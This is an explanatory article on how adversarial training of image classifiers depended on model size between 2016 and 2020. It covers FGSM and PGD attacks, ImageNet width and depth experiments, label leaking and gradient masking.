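# Model capacity requirements in early adversarial training of image classifiers, 2016 to 2020

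## What are adversarial training and model capacity?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The classifiers that researchers tried to harden against attack between 2016 and 2020 were neural networks, which pass pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The last layer gives each label a score, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the weights after each batch of images to lower the loss.

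Most of the early evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation.

A network that does well on ordinary test images can still fail on an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an ImageNet network's answer with a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, far too small for a person to notice.

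### Attacks and the perturbation budget

An attack needs a limit, since otherwise it could replace the cat with a dog. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. For example, if a pixel has red, green and blue values of 120, 3 and 250 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, then at ε = 8 the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128. Green may range from 0 to 11 and blue from 242 to 255, because values must stay on the scale. A change of 8 is only about 3% of the scale, but the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much at once.

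Papers on MNIST give ε on a scale of 0 to 1 and usually set it to 0.3, which is about 76 on the 0-to-255 scale. This budget is more reasonable than it sounds because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. It still has a limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

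The simplest attack that matters here is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative. FGSM therefore changes the red value of 120 to 128 if the gradient there is positive and to 112 if it is negative, and applies the same rule to every other pixel value.

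One step of this kind can change a network's output a lot because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average absolute size m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the sum by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for this estimate to be a fair guide.

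Where the loss curves, several small steps do better than a large one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used an iterated form of FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big\}$$

The step size α was 1, and Clip returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted one. At ε = 8 their rule gave ten steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs mainly in where it begins:

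$$x_0 = x + u,\quad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The term u is random noise within the budget, and the projection Π has the same effect as Clip. For CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8, and for MNIST 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. If the noise moves the red value from 120 to 117 and the gradient stays positive, five steps raise it to 127. The sixth step takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128, where it stays.

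A random start also lets researchers check whether the attack is getting stuck at poor local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments supported this conjecture well, but later tests showed it was slightly optimistic.

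All of these attacks are untargeted: any wrong label will do. A targeted attack pushes the image towards a class that the attacker has picked. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio relied on a one-step version called step l.l., for "least likely", which aims at the class the network thinks least probable, y_LL:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The sign is now a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that class. The formula does not contain the true label, which guards against label leaking, where a network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation.

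Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes the images on a different network and uses them against the target. These images often fool the target too, but Kurakin and colleagues found that the attacks strongest against their source network transferred least often. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM images that fooled one ImageNet network also fooled a second copy with a different random initialisation, compared with 13% for the iterated version of step l.l., which fooled its source almost every time.

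### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means attacking the network throughout its training and teaching it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows, and 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the procedure runs PGD on every image against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images, and then discards those images.

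By Danskin's theorem, a tiny change in the weights changes the worst-case loss exactly as it changes the loss on the image with the worst perturbation, so the weight gradient can be taken at the attacked image. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the true maximum, and neither condition holds for networks of this kind. Mądry and colleagues justified the method by observing that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

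If the loss were close to zero for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. PGD finds only a good candidate for the worst δ, so adversarial training provides resistance to attacks about as strong as PGD.

Early adversarial training used either a mix of clean and attacked images or attacked images only, and this difference matters when comparing results. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and weighted each of those 0.3 times as much as a clean image, so attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight. They considered mixing important for large networks that use batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch in training and stored averages at test time. Mądry and colleagues trained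 on attacked images only.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of mixing clean and attacked images, training and testing with step l.l. on ImageNet. With 4 attacked images in each batch of 32, the network reached 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% on attacked ones at ε = 16. With 16 it reached 77.6% and 75.4%, and with all 32 it reached 76.3% and 75.8%. Going from half to all raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Step l.l. is a weak, one-step attack, so these results do not show which mixture would be better against PGD.

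### Capacity

The lowest achievable worst-case loss depends on the network as well as the training. Mądry and colleagues argued that a boundary that keeps whole boxes of permitted images on the right side has to be more complicated than one that separates single points, and so requires a larger network. Network size in this sense is usually called capacity, and papers measure it by depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters in each layer) or the total number of parameters.

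The number of weights in a convolutional network grows faster with width than with depth. Each filter in a layer slides over the image and has a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, for every channel arriving from the previous layer. A layer with 16 incoming channels and 16 filters therefore has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights. Doubling the width of the whole network gives the layer 32 incoming channels and 32 filters, so it has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, four times as many. Extra depth only adds more layers of the same kind.

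*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced a family of CIFAR-10 networks that became a common choice for robustness work. Their names give depth and then width, so WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and twice the filters of the original thin design. At depth 40, widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gave 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters, so each doubling of width roughly quadrupled the count. At width 8, the count grew roughly in proportion to the layers added, by 6.2 million from 16 to 22 layers and by 18.5 million from 22 to 40.

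Parameter count is a rough measure of capacity, because networks of similar size can differ in how well they learn even without adversarial attacks. WRN-28-10 and WRN-40-8 have 36.5 and 35.7 million parameters, yet after standard training, which uses only unaltered images, their error rates on CIFAR-10 were 4.17% and 4.66%.

### What the attack steps cost

Ordinary training needs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch to compute the gradient for the weights. Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes, so 7-step PGD needs about eight times as much computation as standard training. FGSM has one step and doubles the computation, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) noted in *Fast is better than free*.

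Measured training times are somewhat lower. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for standard training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with 7-step PGD, 6.9 times as long. This may be partly because a backward pass takes less computation when it needs only the pixel gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts an attack step as two forward passes and an ordinary training step as three. By that count, 7-step PGD would take (7 × 2 + 3) / 3, or about 5.7, times as much computation as standard training.

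Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters and the arithmetic in each pass, so 7-step PGD on the wider network takes something like 32 times the computation of standard training on the original. ImageNet required even more computation. According to Shafahi and colleagues, two groups that trained against multi-step attacks on it used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

### Reading a robustness figure

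Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack, and any report of it must specify both the attack and ε. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network, the wide one that Mądry and colleagues trained against 7-step PGD, with every attack at ε = 8.

| Attack | Gradients come from | Accuracy | Robustness ratio |
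|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | 1.00 |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% | 0.64 |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% | 0.57 |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% | 0.52 |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% | 0.74 |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with standard training | 86.0% | 0.99 |

Depending on the row, this network resists nearly all attacks or is wrong more than half the time. Each figure is also an upper limit on the true robustness, because an image may have an adversarial example that the attack failed to find.

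The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues adopted this ratio to see whether the gap between the two was closing, since larger networks also do better on clean images. A ratio above 1 would mean that the network was more accurate under attack than on clean images, a sign of a faulty attack. The ratio can also rise when both accuracies fall. Shafahi and colleagues devised a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses each batch several times. With 8 repeats, their network had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, a ratio of 0.545. With 10 repeats, both accuracies were lower, at 83.94% and 46.31%, but the ratio was higher, at 0.552.

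By 2020, better attacks had broken many published defences, so Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers but can make this gradient too small for PGD to use. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients do not lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist.

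AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size automatically, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks.

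Croce and Hein ran this evaluation on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training with PGD lost fairly little accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while a 2019 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The new results reversed the order of these two models, so comparisons that rest on a single weak attack can be unreliable.

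AutoAttack has since become the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020). It also accepts attacks designed for a specific defence where AutoAttack may be too weak. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at ε = 8 and 30 ImageNet models at ε = 4.

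## What did the first ImageNet experiments find about model size?

The suggestion that adversarial training calls for a larger network predates the ImageNet experiments. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 240 units in each hidden layer on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which lowered its error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the network still misclassified some attacked versions of its own training images. To fix this, they widened each layer to 1,600 units, which multiplied the number of weights between one hidden layer and the next by about 44. They also began using error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on attacked ones had not.

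With standard training, the larger network overfitted slightly and did worse than the small one, with an error of 1.14%. After adversarial training it did better, averaging 0.782% over five runs against the small network's 0.84%. The differences are tiny, though. That improvement is about six of the 10,000 test digits, and the worst of the five runs beat the small network by only one digit.

Error under attack changed much more, from 89.4% on a network of this kind after standard training to 17.9% on the large network after adversarial training, both measured with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no matching figure for the small network after adversarial training, and they had changed the stopping rule along with the width, so these results don't isolate the effect of width. They nevertheless concluded that adversarial training is clearly useful only when a model has the capacity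 to learn to resist adversarial examples. A linear classifier clearly lacks that capacity because it cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues tried the method on ImageNet, after earlier work had used only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used Inception v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) had designed in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* to get high accuracy from limited computation. It has 42 layers and just under 25 million parameters. Most of the layers are in ten Inception blocks, each of which sends its input through several parallel stacks of convolutions and joins the results.

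Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines with 32 images on each, so every update used 1,600 images. They ran about 150,000 updates, or about 240 million images counting repeats, because accuracy peaked around then and later fell by a fraction of a percent. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, which let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training for longer, up to 40,000 updates, lowered accuracy against large perturbations by as much as 4 percentage points.

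From then on, they attacked half of the images in each batch. They used step l.l. partly because a network trained on FGSM images was more accurate under attack than on clean images, a symptom of label leaking.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε from image to image because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, took its absolute value, and allowed nothing above 16. About 70% of values drawn this way are below 8, and the average is about 5.8, so their tests at ε = 16 were at the upper limit of the training range.

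Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had replaced whole batches with attacked images without losing accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain why ImageNet networks with batch normalization need some clean images in each batch. One likely reason is that if training batches contain only attacked images, the stored averages used at test time describe only attacked images.

Even with the mixture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point, whereas it had raised clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, meaning it keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization helps when a dataset is small and overfitting is the main problem. ImageNet networks make many errors even on their training images, so regularizing them further can do more harm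 than good. If that explanation is right, a larger network should recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Two more Inception blocks

Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of model size by adding two Inception blocks to the network, for twelve in all. They trained the original and deeper networks with and without adversarial training, then attacked all four with step l.l. The table gives the share of validation images that each network labelled correctly.

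| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Normal | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper | Standard | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

The deeper network gained fewer percentage points from adversarial training than the normal network at all four budgets, although they wrote that it benefits more. At ε = 8 adversarial training added 45.6 points to the deeper network and 47.3 to the normal one, and at the other three budgets the deeper network gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points less. The deeper network had started from a better position, leading by 2.8 points at ε = 8 after standard training and by 1.1 after adversarial training. As a share of errors, the benefit at ε = 8 was the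 same, with adversarial training eliminating 65% of each network's mistakes.

Other measures support the claim better. The deeper network did better than the normal one at every ε, and adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the normal network. Its robustness ratio was also higher for small perturbations, at 0.965 compared with 0.947 for ε = 2. This advantage shrank as ε grew, and at ε = 16 the ratios were nearly identical, at 0.953 and 0.952.

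The 1.1-point difference is also about what one might get by training the same network again. Kurakin and colleagues trained normal-sized networks with the same recipe for two other comparisons, one of activation functions and one of batch mixtures, and those scored 75.5% and 76.1% at ε = 8. Together with the normal-sized network in the table, which scored 74.5%, they span 1.6 points, and the deeper network's 75.6% falls within that range. The random choice of test images explains little of this spread, since with 50,000 images it shifts a score by only about 0.4 points either way.

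The case for depth is stronger at ε = 2. The three normal networks scored 73.5%, 74.6% and 73.8%, all below the deeper network's 75.4%. The deeper network also beat all three on clean images, by about half a point. The experiment gives fair evidence that extra depth helps a little against small perturbations, but almost none that it helps against large ones.

### Networks from half to double width

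Kurakin and colleagues acknowledged that adding blocks changes many things about a network besides its size. In their second test, they kept the design fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by the same factor, between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, so the networks ranged from about 6 million parameters to nearly 100 million. None was small enough to show whether a tiny network would fail to learn.

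The experiments compared two networks at each width, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. Clean accuracy kept rising with width, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The robustness ratios were published as curves, so the direction of the effect is easier to judge than its size.

After standard training, the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy was highest in networks of intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that networks become more robust with size until they are large enough to overfit in some respect. This cannot be ordinary overfitting, which would also have lowered clean accuracy.

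Other comparisons of networks with standard training from the same period reached opposite results. Rozsa and colleagues compared eight ImageNet classifiers in 2016 and found that the more accurate ones were generally more robust, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The classifiers in both studies differ in design as well as size, so neither study isolates the effect of width. But the disagreement is a reason not to draw broad conclusions from where the peak fell in one family of networks.

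After adversarial training, the ratio against one-step attacks rose with width across the whole range and came close to 1 at double width. Kurakin and colleagues could not train networks large enough to find where the rise would end. Against iterative attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with width but never came close to 1.

Doubling the width can have added only a few hundredths to the ratio against step l.l. for most budgets, because it was already 0.95 or 0.96 at normal width. The networks had also trained on that type of attack, so the near-perfect ratio is less interesting than the rise against iterative attacks, which were not used in training.

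### Attacks with many steps

Kurakin and colleagues tested the normal-sized network against the iterative versions of FGSM and step l.l., which take 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative step l.l. | Standard | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative step l.l. | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | Standard | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
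| Iterative FGSM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly after a one-step attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% after an attack of twenty smaller steps. Against this kind of iterative attack, adversarial training raised accuracy by about 6 points at ε = 2 and by less than 1 point at ε = 16. Against iterative FGSM, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that training on one-step attacks gives no robustness to iterative ones.

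A year later, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that the same adversarially trained Inception v3 was less robust than it had appeared, even to one-step attacks. Their modified attack first moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for step l.l. from the new position. It still needed only one gradient. They ran the same test on Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that they had trained with the same recipe. The table converts their error rates at ε = 16 into accuracies.

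| Network | Training | Step l.l. | Random move, then step l.l. | Two iterative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The random move cut the accuracy of the trained Inception v3 by more than half. It did more damage than a second gradient step, so a random direction was a better first move than the gradient for attacking this network. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss curved so sharply very close to each image that the gradient there was a poor predictor of the loss farther away. They also found that the trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 36.3% on images made on a different network, Inception v4, and 26.6% on images made on itself. An attacker with full access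 to a network should do at least as well as one without it, and when it does worse, the usual reason is gradient masking.

In one-step training, the loss falls if the network learns to resist every permitted perturbation, but it also falls if the network's gradient stops leading step l.l. to damaging images. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a network with high expressive power can reach either solution. A wider network may therefore have a higher ratio against step l.l. because it resists attacks better or because its gradient is less useful to the attack. Kurakin and colleagues tested their widened networks with step l.l. and the two iterative attacks, none of which starts from a random point.

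After adversarial training, the larger network in the table reached 62.5% accuracy against the random move, compared with 35.2% for Inception v3, but much of that lead existed before the training. Adversarial training raised accuracy against the random move by 18.8 points for the larger network and 15.2 for Inception v3, and accuracy against two iterative steps by 28.3 and 28.0 points. The two networks also differ in design, so this is not a controlled test of size. As in the depth test, the larger network finished well ahead, but adversarial training added about as much accuracy to the smaller one.

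### The guess that much larger networks might be needed

Kurakin and colleagues tried to fix weakness against iterative attacks by training on them, but this produced no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. It also took a lot of compute, with 21 pairs of forward and backward passes for each attacked image at ε = 16 if they kept the step rule from their tests. They guessed that resisting "such a large class of inputs" might take much larger models.

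They presented this only as a possibility. They gave no accuracies for the failed attempt and did not say whether they had repeated it with the double-width network, which would have been the natural first test. Their evidence was indirect, in that wider networks tended to do better against iterative attacks after one-step training.

Some of their other results suggest that factors besides size also mattered. In one experiment they kept Inception v3 at its normal size and replaced its activation function, the non-linear function that follows each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero and passes positive ones through unchanged. One replacement rises to a peak at an input of about 3 and then falls back towards zero. After training on step l.l., the network with this function scored 47.0% against the iterative version of that attack at ε = 2, compared with 30.2% for ReLU.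 At ε = 4 it scored 25.8%, compared with 8.0% for ReLU. It lost about 2 points of clean accuracy, and at ε = 16 it was nearly as vulnerable as the others, scoring 2.4%. A function that flattens out can also weaken the gradients that an attack relies on, so part of this gain may be gradient masking.

The first serious test of the guess gave results consistent with it. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained the same Inception v3 on a mix of clean images and PGD images with random starts. Training took about six days on dozens of GPUs. Against the strongest of a range of attacks with ε up to 16, the network reached 3.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the one-step network of 2016 and 0.7% after standard training. A gain of 2.4 points from a better training attack is what one would expect if the network were too small, but Kannan and colleagues did not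 vary its size, so other causes remain possible. Researchers later trained larger networks on multi-step attacks at this scale, including ResNets of 101 and 152 layers with 30-step PGD at ε = 16 in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018).

The failure of one-step training turned out to have little to do with model size. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained one network design with FGSM at ε = 8 and tested it against 50-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 0% when each training attack began at the clean image and 44% when the attack began at a random point within the budget. They also reached 43% on ImageNet using one-step training with random starts, though at ε = 2, an eighth of the largest budget that Kurakin and colleagues had used.

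## What is label leaking, and how does it distort comparisons between models?

Kurakin and colleagues avoided FGSM in their main ImageNet experiments because a network trained with it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen with a working attack. An Inception v3 trained on FGSM images scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8. A network trained with step l.l., for the same number of updates and at the same learning rate, scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on step l.l. images.

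The FGSM attack raised the network's accuracy instead of lowering it. The gap of 12.1 points means that the network misclassified at least 6,050 of the 50,000 validation images when they were clean but classified them correctly after the attack. Accuracy was also higher under attack than on clean images at the other budgets, reaching 86.2% at ε = 2 and 87.0% at ε = 16.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking and defined it for single images. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies a corresponding example made without it. For example, the label "cat" has leaked if the network classifies a cat photograph correctly after FGSM but as a dog after step l.l. The definition is a little loose because step l.l. may just be the stronger attack on that photograph, so a few leaked labels are weak evidence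 of the effect. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is much stronger evidence.

Leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST classifier Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2014 leaked too. It leaked the most at ε = 0.3, where it leaked 79 of the 10,000 test labels. FGSM made that classifier misread about 1,800 digits at ε = 0.25, so 79 extra correct answers were easy to miss.

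### How a perturbation can reveal the label

FGSM can give the label away because the label determines the perturbation in a regular way. The simplest case is a classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which scores an image as w·x + b. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = -\,y\,\sigma\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big)\,w$$

where σ is a function whose value always lies between 0 and 1. FGSM keeps only the signs, so the perturbation is −yε·sign(w). Every image in class +1 receives exactly the same pattern, and every image in class −1 receives its opposite. Anyone who knew the two patterns could name the class without looking at the picture.

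In FGSM training, the attack computes a pattern from the true label, and the optimiser then trains the network to predict that label. Recognising the pattern lowers the loss just as well as recognising the object. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the next attack probably produces similar patterns. A linear classifier cannot exploit them because the pattern always lowers its score for the right class, but a deep network can because it can respond differently to the full-strength pattern than to a faint trace of it.

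This explanation fits two other findings by Kurakin and colleagues. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when the attack took many steps. They presumed that many small steps produce more varied perturbations, which are harder to recognise.

### Which one-step attacks leak

Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on a range of one-step perturbations and tested most of them with FGSM after 90,000 updates. The table gives accuracy under FGSM, with the robustness ratio at ε = 8 in the last column.

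| Trained on | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Ratio at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 1.14 |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% | 0.54 |
| Step towards maximum uncertainty | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 0.78 |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% | 1.00 |
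| Step l.l. | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 1.00 |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% | 0.46 |

FGSM training gave the highest accuracy under attack and the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Kurakin and colleagues recommended training with step l.l. or a random target class instead, because both did well on clean and attacked images.

Even those two rows look too good. Both networks did better at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, although an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows. Their ratios were also 1.00, compared with 0.95 for the step l.l. network at the start of this section, which was tested on step l.l. images. The comparison is between separate runs, but the difference suggests that an FGSM test overstates a network's robustness even if the network never trained on FGSM images.

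The attack that uses the predicted label is identical to FGSM on every image that the network already classifies correctly, about three quarters of the validation set. Training on it should therefore have taught the network to recognize nearly the same patterns, but for unclear reasons it raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8 by only 3 points.

### Leaking without the true label

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) proposed a different explanation in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a mix of clean and step l.l. images, so the training attack did not use the true label. The network still scored 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% on clean images. It scored 9.2% against iterative FGSM at ε = 4.

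Na and colleagues traced the effect to the shape of the loss. FGSM works only if the direction that raises the loss at the clean image keeps raising it throughout the step. To check this, they measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean and attacked versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images. After one-step adversarial training, the correlation fell faster along the attack direction than along a random direction, and it was slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. Where it is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a single step of 16 can go well past the point where the loss is highest.

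They also found that gradients at step l.l. images stayed similar to those at FGSM images, which would explain why training on one attack protects against the other. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of training on one-step attacks.

The reversal explains why a large one-step attack does little harm, but it does not fully explain why the attack can raise accuracy above its clean level. An attack that overshoots into a harmless region should leave accuracy about where it was. To classify more images correctly, the network needs additional information about the true label, which could only come from the perturbation. The results of Na and colleagues fit this. At ε = 16, their network scored 90.7% against step l.l., which is below its clean accuracy, and 95.2% against FGSM, which uses the true label. The true label therefore seems to matter at test time even if it played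 no part in training.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues attributed the high scores to gradient masking, without referring to labels. They estimated how close step l.l. came to the highest loss that an iterative attack could reach. It achieved 19% of that loss on an Inception v3 with standard training and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the standard model and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

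The network's gradients grew from an average size of 0.10 to 0.17, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. Tramèr and colleagues also searched around each of 500 correctly classified images for damaging directions close to the gradient. At ε of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest.

Attack images made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made on an Inception v3 with standard training. If adversarial training had only taught the network to resist strong perturbations, the perturbations made on it should have stayed strong against Inception v4, which had not learned that resistance.

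Generating training attacks without the true label prevents label leaking but not gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on step l.l., which does not use the true label, yet Tramèr and colleagues more than halved its accuracy by adding a random step before the attack. Masking can bring accuracy under attack close to clean accuracy, while a score well above clean accuracy suggests that the network is also inferring the label from the perturbation.

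### What this does to comparisons of size

A larger network may be better at exploiting these artefacts. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images at ε = 8, one ten times as wide as the other. The narrower network reached 90.9% accuracy against FGSM and the wider one 95.1%, but both scored 0.0% against PGD.

The same wide design reached 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that a wide enough network loses no accuracy under attack.

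Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to label leaking, since FGSM produces a limited set of examples that a network can overfit. Gradient masking would also lead to the same 0.0%. The narrow network could already fit the FGSM examples, so the extra capacity only improved the fit. Mądry and colleagues added that FGSM can be a reasonable training attack for small ε, where the loss is often close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

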